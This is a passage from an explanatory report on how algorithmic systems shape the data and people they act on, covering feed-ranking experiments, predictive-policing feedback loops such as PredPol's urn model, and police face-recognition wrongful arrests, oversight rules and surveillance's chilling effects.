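The music-market experiment of Salganik and colleagues avoided this problem by creating eight separate worlds, so that participants influenced only others in their own world. Similarly, a platform could randomly assign whole groups of connected users, such as towns or networks of friends, to different rankings. It could also vary the share of users with the new feed from group to group. Comparing users with the same feed in groups with different shares would then show how much other people's feeds affect them.

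This requires many more participants, because people in the same group tend to resemble and influence one another. With m people in each group, statisticians divide the total sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how similar people in a group are, from 0 to 1. If a platform had 100 groups of 100 people and ρ were 0.05, its 10,000 participants would provide about as much information as 1,680 independent ones. The groups also aren't fully separate, since a national newspaper or a well-known politician writes for all of them.

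To study writers directly, a platform could randomly vary how much its ranking rewards certain kinds of post from each writer, then track what they write over the following months. It would also have to record any retraining during that time.

Studying a change across a whole platform captures all its indirect effects, but the results are hard to interpret. Bagchi and colleagues compared news views across Facebook before and after Meta's changes, but they had no comparison group under the old ranking, so they could not separate the effects of those changes from everything else that happened after the election. If a platform introduced a change in some countries before others, the countries still waiting could serve as a comparison. Models can also explore long-term effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025),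 for example, models how engagement ranking affects an audience over time. The results of such models depend on assumptions about how people respond, which experiments would have to check.

Most of these designs need a platform's help. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that platforms rarely collaborate with researchers in this way. Browser extensions let researchers run experiments without the platform's help, but they change only the feeds of people who install them.

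Legislation might give researchers another opportunity. Australia plans to make platforms let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, according to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026). But few people may use the option. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people across six countries, only about a fifth wanted to turn such recommendations off. If Australians behave similarly, most feeds will still be ranked and writers will have little reason to change. Those who opt out will also be a self-selected group, and they may keep the accounts they followed while the algorithm was on. Researchers would learn more if a country made the chronological feed the default for everyone.

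## How crime prediction affects the records it learns from

Police software that forecasts crime from past records may affect the records it later learns from. It predicts where crime is most likely, and commanders send patrols there. Officers can come across crime only in the places they go, and the crimes they record go into the next forecast. This is a case of performative prediction, since acting on the forecast changes the data. A recommender feed has a similar effect, because people can click only on the posts it shows them.

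Some crime records depend on where police patrol much more than others. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, distinguish reported crime, which residents tell the police about, from discovered crime, which officers record because they were there. A burglary victim can phone the police regardless of where officers patrol. Drug possession seldom has a victim who calls, so the police mostly learn of it by searching people.

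Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime. In each, residents report 20 burglaries a month, and a patrol that spent the month there would find 5 drug offences. If the only patrol goes to the northern district, the records show 25 crimes in the north and 20 in the south. A forecast based on all the records will predict more crime in the north, while one based only on the burglaries will predict the same amount in both districts.

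### What the software calculates

The best-documented forecasting software comes from PredPol, an American company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe its method, which borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. The software divides a city into boxes 150 metres square and estimates the crime rate in box n at time t as

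λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

The background rate μₙ reflects how much crime the police recorded in the box over the past year. Each crime at an earlier time tᵢ raises the estimate for a while, because burglars often return to the same area. The number θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. The software ranks the boxes and shows officers the top 20.

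The formula has no term for where the police have been. If an officer spends more time in a box and records more crime there, the estimate rises just as it would if crime had increased. Mohler and colleagues suggest that future models might include patrol times and locations, but they suggest this because patrols appeared to deter crime in their field trials.

### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues reduce the cycle to a model with one officer and two districts, A and B. Each ball in an urn represents a recorded crime and is marked with its district. Each day a ball is drawn and put back, and the officer patrols the district marked on it. If the officer finds a crime, another ball for that district goes into the urn. The share of B balls is therefore both B's share of recorded crime and the chance that the next patrol goes to B.

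Even when crime is equally common in both districts, the urn does not reliably settle at the even split that would match the crime rates. District A's long-run share of the balls is random, and the odds depend on the balls the urn started with. If it starts with one ball for each district, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with six for A and four for B, A's share averages 60 per cent, but in about a third of cases it ends up below 45 or above 75 per cent.

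Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. If the urn holds a balls for A and b for B, the chance that the next new ball is for B is

0.11b / (0.10a + 0.11b).

When the urn holds equal numbers of balls, the chance that the next ball added is B's is 52.4 per cent. That chance rises to 62.3 per cent when B has 60 per cent of the balls, and to 90.8 per cent when B has 90 per cent. Because the chance is always slightly higher than B's current share, that share tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100 per cent in the long run, even though B has only 52.4 per cent of the crime.

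B may take a very long time to dominate, however. With rates this close and equal numbers at the start, the number of A's balls would have to grow roughly 3.5 billion-fold before B held nine-tenths of the urn. Over a few years of patrols, early luck would matter more than the difference in crime. B takes over much faster if the rates are further apart or if old records expire, as they do in PredPol's software.

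Ensign and colleagues assume that a district's share of the police should match its share of the crime. A police chief might reasonably prefer to send most patrols to the districts with the most crime, but would still need to know how much more crime they have, and the urn model greatly exaggerates the difference.

### How residents' reports weaken the loop

Residents' reports add balls for both districts wherever the officer goes. The table shows B's long-run share of patrols, calculated with Ensign and colleagues' equation. The calculation assumes that both reports and discoveries follow the true crime rates.

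| Crime rates in A and B | B's share of crime | Patrols to B, discovered crime only | Patrols to B, both kinds weighted equally | Patrols to B, reported crime only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% | 52.4% |
| 10% and 20% | 66.7% | 100% | 73.2% | 66.7% |

Giving reports half the weight is enough to stop the runaway feedback, and when the districts are similar it removes nearly all of the error. More error remains when the districts differ, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

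Reported crime has its own bias. People who distrust the police may not call them, so a district can have plenty of crime and few reports. A forecast that uses only reports will repeat this error, but crimes discovered on patrols that the forecast guided won't add to it.

### Correcting for where patrols went

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that makes a record less likely to count if police visit the district often. When the officer finds a crime, somebody draws a second ball from the urn, and the new ball goes in only if the second one belongs to the other district. Suppose A has had 90 per cent of the patrols over 1,000 days:

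| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol days | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found per visit | 10% | 11% |
| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
| Chance of keeping each record | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept, on average | 9 | 9.9 |

In the uncorrected records, A appears to have about eight times as much crime as B. The corrected records have a ratio of 10 to 11, the same as the true crime rates, so the urn moves towards the right split.

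This discards about four-fifths of the records. Another option is to keep them all and divide each district's total by its share of the patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 11/0.1 = 110 for B. A site can adjust a video's clicks in the same way, by dividing them by the number of times it showed the video. If the data also include reported crimes, the correction should apply only to crimes discovered by patrols.

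To use either version, a police force has to know which records came from patrols and how often patrols went to each place. It also needs visits to be comparable. If officers search twice as many people per visit in district A, they will find more crime there even if both districts have the same crime rate, and correcting for the number of visits will not remove that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discoveries don't follow the true crime rate.

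### Drug crime in Oakland

The urn model builds on an earlier simulation of Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) wanted to compare police records with an independent estimate of crime. They chose drug offences because a national health survey covers drug use. They combined the survey's results with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

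Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups were estimated to use drugs at about the same rate.

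The forecasts reproduced a pattern already in the records, so that result does not depend on a feedback loop. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran the simulation again and added 20 per cent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police. The algorithm then estimated an increasingly high probability that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

Ensign and colleagues later used the Oakland data in their urn model. The area with the most drug records started with 609 balls and a randomly chosen area with 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated daily drug use differed far less, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents, so the first area should have received 61 per cent of the patrols. When only discovered crime counted, it ended up with all the patrols. Counting discovered and reported crime equally reduced the error, and the correction brought the area's share close to 61 per cent. When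 they also applied the correction to the data going into PredPol's algorithm, its forecasts were still noisy but varied around the right ratio.

These are simulations, and Lum and Isaac assumed the extra 20 per cent rather than observing it. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, points out that their study did not involve any actual PredPol forecasts. PredPol did not forecast drug crime either. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company explained that enforcement of drug laws can vary between neighbourhoods and officers. In effect, it accepted the danger of using data on discovered crime and chose other data.

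Another objection is that people don't always use drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession. She adds that the loop would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. She is right, because the simulated growth depends only on patrols finding extra crime. But her reply doesn't establish how much extra crime real patrols find, or whether those findings are used in the next forecast.

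### Patrols that may reduce crime

A patrol can also prevent crime, which the urn model leaves out. If the officers' presence keeps burglars away from a box, residents will report fewer burglaries and the forecast for that box will fall. This would work against the runaway feedback.

Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol's method in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately marked boxes on a map, and the researchers chose at random which map officers received. The officers did not know that there were two kinds of map. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which the police usually learn about from victims.

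The algorithm repeatedly selected the same places. In the Southwest division, 97 per cent of its boxes reappeared the next day and 62 per cent a month later, compared with 27 per cent and 3 per cent of the analyst's boxes. A runaway loop requires this kind of repetition, but long-lasting burglary hotspots would also produce it.

Mohler and colleagues estimate that an average amount of patrol time in the algorithm's boxes reduced crime by 7.4 per cent, or 4.3 crimes a week in each division. Although the trial had a random design, this estimate is less secure because it compares days when officers spent more or less time in the boxes, and the researchers did not assign that time at random. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, so they may have patrolled more on days that were already quiet.

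The random assignment allows a fair comparison between the two kinds of map. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of the target crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. A small difference could still have gone undetected. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler estimate that the analysts' maps reduced crime by 3.5 per cent, and concede that the data are too imprecise to show that the algorithm's maps did better. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham founded PredPol, and three of their co-authors on the 2015 study sat on its advisory board.

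In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 per cent of the target crimes (46 of 986) on days when officers did not have its map and 3.9 per cent (38 of 981) on days when they did. Deterrence would explain the fall, but a difference this small could easily be chance. The trial therefore provides only weak evidence that patrols lowered the counts, and no evidence that they inflated them.

### Race and arrests in Los Angeles

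Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the algorithm changed who was arrested. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly.

But officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days. The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, so Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests per 100 crimes.

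| Division | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the fall in Foothill is statistically significant. The feedback loop would need more arrests in the places a forecast selects, but here those arrests had little chance to affect later forecasts because the algorithm used reports of burglary and theft. If a police force included drug arrests in the data, those arrests would affect later forecasts. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or offences that officers can choose whether to act on.

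This is fairly good evidence that forecasts of reported crime did not make arrests in Los Angeles more racially unequal than analysts' maps did. But the analysts may have been sending patrols to the same communities for years, so comparing the forecasts with their maps can't show whether arrests were already biased. The study also did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest, which are far more common than arrests and may matter just as much to the people stopped.

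### Chicago's list of people

Forecasts about people can also create a loop through arrests. In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people whom a model and department staff had identified as at high risk of gun violence. The model estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim by counting how many of the person's co-arrestees were later killed, and how many people arrested with those co-arrestees were later killed (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016, *Predictions put into practice*).

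Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with others who had similar risk scores, arrest histories and demographics but were not on it. After a year, those on the list were no less likely than the others to be victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Homicides in the city were already falling before the list came out, and they fell further afterwards.

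The extra arrests may have come from how police used the list. Commanders had little guidance on using it, and more than two-thirds of the 48 management presentations that the researchers observed did not mention it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects in unsolved shootings. If so, a forecast of who might be shot affected whom police arrested for shootings.

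This supports one part of the loop, in which a forecast leads to more arrest records. New arrests could also have raised somebody's later score, since the model counted people arrested together, but the study did not test this because it evaluated only the first version of the list. The list was also not random. Police staff had adjusted it using their own intelligence, so they may have added people they already suspected for reasons the comparison could not take into account.

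### Forecasts without patrols

Checking forecasts for places that police did not patrol keeps patrols from influencing the results. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) did this for 23,631 forecasts that Geolitica made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Each forecast was for one type of crime, and fewer than 100 matched a later reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a per cent. An extract in Slashdot's post of the same title gives the rate as 0.6 per cent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 per cent for burglary.

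These rates are very low, but they are hard to judge without knowing how often a random forecast would have been right. In the Los Angeles trial, the 4.7 per cent of crimes that fell in Southwest's unpatrolled boxes amounted to 46 crimes in roughly 4,700 boxes, so only about 1 per cent of those forecasts came true. The same number of random boxes would have contained about 10 crimes, or 1 per cent of the total. A forecast can be much better than chance and still nearly always wrong, because a burglary is unlikely in any one small area on any one day.

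The Plainfield check gives reason to doubt that the forecasts were useful to officers there, but it is not evidence for or against the feedback loop, because without patrols there were no discovered crimes to feed back. The check also missed any crimes that residents did not report.

None of these field studies traced how records made by patrols changed later forecasts. A police force could do this by patrolling a random half of the forecast boxes, labelling each crime as reported to police or discovered by patrols, and running the software with and without the discovered crimes. The experiment would have to run for months, because a bias that grows with each cycle might be too small to notice at first.

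### Drivers with suspicious routes and finances

Crime prediction in the United States now also covers drivers' movements. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a programme that the US Border Patrol started about ten years ago and expanded over the past five. Cameras record number plates, and an algorithm flags cars based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then ask local police to stop the driver for something minor, such as speeding, without revealing the real reason.

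In 2022, sheriff's deputies in Texas stopped Alek Schott after an overnight business trip from Houston to a town nearer the Mexican border. They held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. The deputy said afterwards that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". By contrast, a former agent told Tau and Burke that the programme in California found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. Another former official, from a different area, knew of no successes that relied on plate patterns alone. The Border Patrol has not published figures that would show how often such stops find contraband.

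In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the Border Patrol also has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which study financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police. Techdirt's *Predictive policing stories* quotes the report's main example, a man driving across Montana whom police stopped for an obstructed number plate and charged with driving under the influence. According to a government document in his case, an agent reviewed databases and noticed "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity".

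The quoted passages show that an agent used financial information to choose a driver, but not whether software flagged him first. They don't establish Techdirt's conclusion that the government feeds bank records in bulk to an algorithm.

Stops like these seem to be spreading. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, cites cases in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin that the American Civil Liberties Union has collected.

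It is not publicly known whether the results of stops are fed back into the Border Patrol's software. Tau and Burke could not find out exactly how the algorithm defines an odd route, and their report does not mention retraining. The former agent says he got better at recognising suspicious patterns, which suggests that people learn from the results. The feedback loop may therefore run partly through agents' judgement, even if the algorithm never changes.

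Number-plate data depend less on past stops than patrol records do, because a camera logs every passing car. But officers can find contraband only in the cars they search. Suppose they search 100 flagged cars and find drugs in 10. If drugs would also turn up in 10 of every 100 unflagged cars, the flag is useless, but the agency can't tell this from searches of flagged cars alone. This problem would get worse if the agency recorded only the successful searches, or put new cameras on roads where searches had succeeded.

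Secrecy about the reasons for the stops would make such a bias harder to correct. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that when a tip comes from another agency, he usually writes only that the stop was "subsequent to prior knowledge". Anyone who later trained a forecasting model on local arrest records could not tell which arrests began with an algorithm's flag, so they could not give those arrests less weight.

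## How officers and the people they watch respond to surveillance technology

Police use crime forecasts to choose where to patrol and face-recognition searches to find people to investigate, but officers decide how to act on the results. They can check a name suggested by face recognition against other evidence or assume it is correct. People under surveillance may respond by giving up crime, hiding their faces or avoiding places that keep records.

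### From a blurry image to an arrest

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Fifteen months later police arrested Robert Williams for the theft in front of his wife and two small daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan filed for Williams, sets out his side's allegations about how this happened. The city settled without admitting liability, although its police chief had publicly called the detective's work "clearly sloppy".

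The search began with a still from the shop's security video. The camera was high up, the light was poor and the brim of a cap hid part of the man's face. A detective can refuse to search with such a picture, but Detroit had no rules on image quality at the time. The detective on this case sent it to a police analyst, who forwarded it to the Michigan State Police.

The state's software compared the face with stored photographs and returned hundreds of possible matches. Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner who could have rejected them all, chose Williams. She later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern", according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). The photograph she chose came from an expired driving licence. The state also had his current licence photograph, and the software's failure to return it as a likely match was a reason for doubt. The report sent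 to Detroit's police carried a prominent warning that Coulson's finding was not a positive identification. It left out the other candidates and the software's similarity score, and the police did not ask for them.

Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case, could have checked where Williams was during the theft and learned that Williams was driving home from work outside the city. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face, but the company did not want to make its staff appear in court. Bussa instead showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. Another detective had already told her about the face match. She compared the photographs with a still she had brought and picked Williams.

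Bussa wrote the warrant request the same day. He called the match a "hit" and did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief. A sergeant who worked in timekeeping approved the request, and then a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it without receiving the video. The officers questioning Williams in custody realised he was not the man in the picture only when he held the still up beside his own face, but they said they had no authority to release him.

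### What Detroit changed

The settlement, filed with the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), set rules for nearly every step. The court can enforce them until June 2028.

| Step | Detroit's rule |
|---|---|
| Image | Police may search only with still images, and only for violent crimes or first-degree home invasion. Examiners must reject unsuitable pictures. |
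| Examiner | A second examiner and a supervisor must sign off. The report must list the picture's flaws and any other photographs of the same person in the database. |
| Line-up | Police need independent evidence first. The witness must have seen the suspect in person, and views one photograph at a time with an officer who does not know which is the suspect's. |
| Arrest | A match plus a line-up is not enough. Two commanders must approve. |
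| Charges | Prosecutors must receive the search reports. |

The rules for line-ups and arrests are probably the most important. A line-up held after a face search depends on the same resemblance as the search, so it is not the independent check it appears to be. The ACLU's lawyers call the result a "rigged lineup" in the *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024).

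How police found a suspect affects how strongly a witness's pick from a line-up points to guilt, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60 per cent of the time when he is in the line-up. If a tip-off led police to an innocent man, the witness might pick him 10 per cent of the time, so a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If software chose the innocent man because he looks like the culprit, the witness might pick him 50 per cent of the time, so a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2. A detective who initially thought guilt and innocence equally likely should be 86 per cent sure of guilt after a pick in the first case, but only 55 per cent sure in the second.

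Adding reviewers doesn't solve this if they all look at the same two faces. Detroit police responded to Williams's arrest with a policy that included three independent sign-offs, according to a police statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Yet in February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match. Fortune (2024) reports that the police chief announced further rules that August, including a requirement for evidence independent of the technology.

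The list of wrongful arrests that Yu and Wessler compiled for the ACLU includes no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new rules work, since wrongful arrests can take years to become public.

### How often police skip the checks

Williams's case was not unusual. The Washington Post identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. These 23 departments may not be typical, and the figure counts departments that did this at least once, so it does not show what share of arrests lacked independent evidence.

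The Post also counted eight wrongful arrests, including Christopher Gatlin's in St. Louis. Detectives had searched with a picture of an attacker whose face was partly covered by a hood and a surgical mask. They showed Gatlin's photograph to the victim, who had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. The victim first pointed to another man. A detective then encouraged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap, and accepted his answer when he switched to Gatlin. A judge threw out the identification, but Gatlin had already spent 16 months in jail, partly for cutting off an ankle monitor while on release.

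Better software would not have prevented every case. In Miami, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's video. But the bank had sent police the wrong clip, and Vernau had been cashing a genuine cheque on the day of the fraud. Detectives could have discovered the mistake from the time stamp.

Yu and Wessler list 14 wrongful arrests, not counting Vernau's. One of those arrested, Kimberlee Williams, spent six months in jail. She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland when police there sought her for bank fraud. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to an email list, and someone on it ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police that the name came from face recognition, but police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her.

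A later check can correct an earlier error only if the person checking knows how police got the suspect's name. Police sometimes withhold this from judges. In a Cleveland murder case described by the ACLU of Ohio, a face recognition search returned pictures of several people. Police then applied for a warrant to search one man's home without revealing that they had used the technology. The trial judge suppressed the evidence found in the home, and prosecutors appealed.

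In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in the city of Florence had arrested for cheque fraud. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw good reason to believe that police would not have obtained a warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the case to continue. The Post had already found four arrests in Florence without independent corroboration. The local prosecutor told the newspaper that he trusted officers to use common sense.

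*Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, published by the trade outlet Biometric Update in response to the Post's investigation, blames officers. A case in Reno, Nevada, partly supports this. An officer there testified in January 2026 that a match required corroboration, that he had none and that the arrest should never have happened, according to a complaint quoted by Biometric Update. But the software also contributes to the errors, because it searches for the people whom officers and witnesses are most likely to mistake for the suspect. The ACLU of Maryland points out that in most of the known cases, police had been warned that a match was not enough and arrested the wrong person anyway.

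### The arithmetic of live scanning

Live face recognition compares everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist. Nearly all of them are not on the list, so even a low error rate can produce as many false alerts as true ones. Suppose 100,000 people pass and 20 of them are on the list. The software detects 90 per cent of those 20 and gives a false alert for one in every 5,000 other people:

true alerts = 20 × 0.9 = 18

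false alerts = 99,980 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 20.

Of the 38 alerts, 18 (47 per cent) are correct, even though the software wrongly flags only 0.02 per cent of the people who are not on the list. It also misses two wanted people.

The accuracy of live facial recognition has varied widely between police deployments. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police recorded 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were false, so only 7 per cent were right. In its annual report on the technology for the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted 10 false alerts among roughly 2,000 after scanning more than 3 million faces, so more than 99 per cent were right.

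The London figures amount to about one false alert per 300,000 faces. At that rate, the example would produce 18 true alerts and, on average, a third of a false one. The rate depends on the algorithm, how similar two faces must be to trigger an alert, and how many people are on the watchlist. Police choose the last two. Requiring a closer match reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people, and police can't tell from a count of alerts how many were missed. Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the imbalance is a reason to keep checking for racial disparities.

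Officers can also reject an alert before they stop anyone. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray followed 42 matches for their 2019 *Independent Report* on the Metropolitan Police's trials. Officers dismissed 16 matches and accepted 26. They lost four of the accepted people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The officers filtered out some of the errors, but they still stopped the wrong person in 14 of the 22 cases.

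### Why people are poor at checking matches

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, though some authors also use the term for unwarranted distrust. Overreliance could explain why police in Florida disbelieved Robert Dillon, who said he was more than 300 miles away when someone tried to lure a child from a restaurant. A facial recognition match was the key evidence they used against his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). But a case like this can't show whether the officers would have treated a colleague's tip differently.

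Experiments can separate these explanations. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard and colleagues asked more than 300 volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some pairs came with an earlier decision, supposedly from a computer or another person. Volunteers who saw a "same person" label were more inclined to agree, and the label had a similar effect whichever source they believed it came from. At least in this task, people seemed to be deferring to an earlier decision rather than to machines. If so, a second examiner who knows what the first one decided is not fully independent. Detroit's rules require a second examiner, but they don't require that examiner to reach a view before learning the first one's choice.

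People also make mistakes when choosing from lists of candidates. The Post describes a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to make false matches with prints at the top of a computer's list. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, David White and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. Training therefore seems to help, while practice alone may not, although the examiner in Williams's case was trained.

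In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) compares 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. They often fail to recognise bad advice, and may override good advice for bad reasons. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty tool look safe and shifts the blame onto the officer overseeing it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

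One reply is that the studies show the failings of badly designed oversight, not of all oversight. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that combining one trained examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The examiners rated the faces without seeing the algorithm's answers, so they and the algorithm could make different mistakes. In an ordinary police search, however, the examiner sees only the candidates the software has already picked.

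Another reply is that oversight can use information the software never had, as when a detective checks phone records or an alibi. Detroit's rule on independent evidence works this way and seems much more promising than telling officers to be careful. Green's demand for proof still applies, though, because officers can dismiss an alibi, as Dillon's case suggests, or count a weak line-up as corroboration. A police force could test its checks by occasionally slipping known false matches into training exercises and counting how many its staff catch.

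Officers can also trust a useful tool too little and ignore its output. Chicago's police often seem to have ignored their list of people at risk of gun violence. A human check can therefore worsen a system's results whether people trust the system too much or too little.

### Cameras and deterrence

Police often hope that people will commit fewer crimes if they know they are being watched. Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) tested this in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 76 evaluations of public cameras from four decades. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them.

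Results varied widely around the average. Cameras worked best in car parks, where crime fell by more than a third, and had no significant effect on violent crime. Schemes reduced crime more when staff actively watched the screens than when the cameras only recorded, and more when cameras were combined with other measures, such as better lighting or more guards. So the same equipment can have different effects depending on how people use it.

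This is fairly good evidence that cameras can reduce some crime, although most of the studies compared areas that researchers had not chosen at random. It does not fully separate deterrence from other explanations, such as staff spotting a thief on a screen and sending an officer to arrest him. Most of the cameras in these studies also lacked face recognition. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, found that violent crime fell more in cities whose police had adopted face recognition. But those cities may differ from others in other ways, and police could have reduced crime by catching offenders rather than deterring them.

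### When people give up lawful activity

Surveillance can also have a chilling effect, where people with no crime to hide give up lawful activity because they think someone may be watching. The best-known measurements of this effect come from the internet. Leslie and colleagues include privacy, self-expression and association among the rights that live face recognition puts at risk.

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, which revealed how much online activity the agency could monitor. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) studied page views for 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before the disclosures, but then dropped by roughly 20 to 30 per cent and continued to decline. Reading an encyclopaedia article about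 a terrorist group is legal, so this looks like a chilling effect that lasted more than a year.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google search volumes in the United States and other countries before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance began. They had people rate how likely each search term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Searches for the riskier terms fell, but only by a few per cent.

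Both studies infer the effect of the disclosures from their timing, so anything else that changed at about the same time could distort the results. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have temporarily raised interest in terrorism. Coincidence is less likely because two different measures fell. But neither study followed individuals, so they can't show who stopped reading or searching, or whether those people found the information elsewhere.

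There is less evidence about face recognition itself. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that local governments in China bought more of the technology after episodes of unrest. Good weather usually makes protests more likely, but it had less effect in places that had bought more face recognition. This may be because some people stayed at home for fear of being identified, because police detained organisers in advance, or both. The result may not apply in countries where protesters face less danger.

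### Avoiding hospitals, banks and other record-keepers

Some people respond to surveillance by avoiding institutions that could help them. Sarah Brayne (2014), in *Surveillance and System Avoidance*, used two large American surveys that followed young people into adulthood. Those who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or jailed were less likely than others to deal with hospitals, banks, schools and formal employers, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to take part in religious groups or volunteer associations, which keep fewer records.

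That contrast is the strongest evidence. If police contact made people withdraw from society, or if isolated people had more contact with police to begin with, they should have avoided churches and clubs too. But the surveys did not establish why people stayed away. Some may have been turned away, since employers often reject applicants with criminal records and banks may refuse people with little money. Avoidance of surveillance is a more convincing explanation for people who put off seeing a doctor when they needed one, because hospitals have less reason to turn them away.

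These responses can change how well the technology works. Someone who avoids banks and formal work leaves fewer recent addresses for police to find. An offender who covers his face leaves a worse picture, and if officers search with it anyway, the risk of being identified as the offender shifts to people who resemble the visible part of his face. The hood and mask had this effect in Gatlin's case, even though the attack was in December 2020 and the attacker may have worn the mask because of the pandemic.

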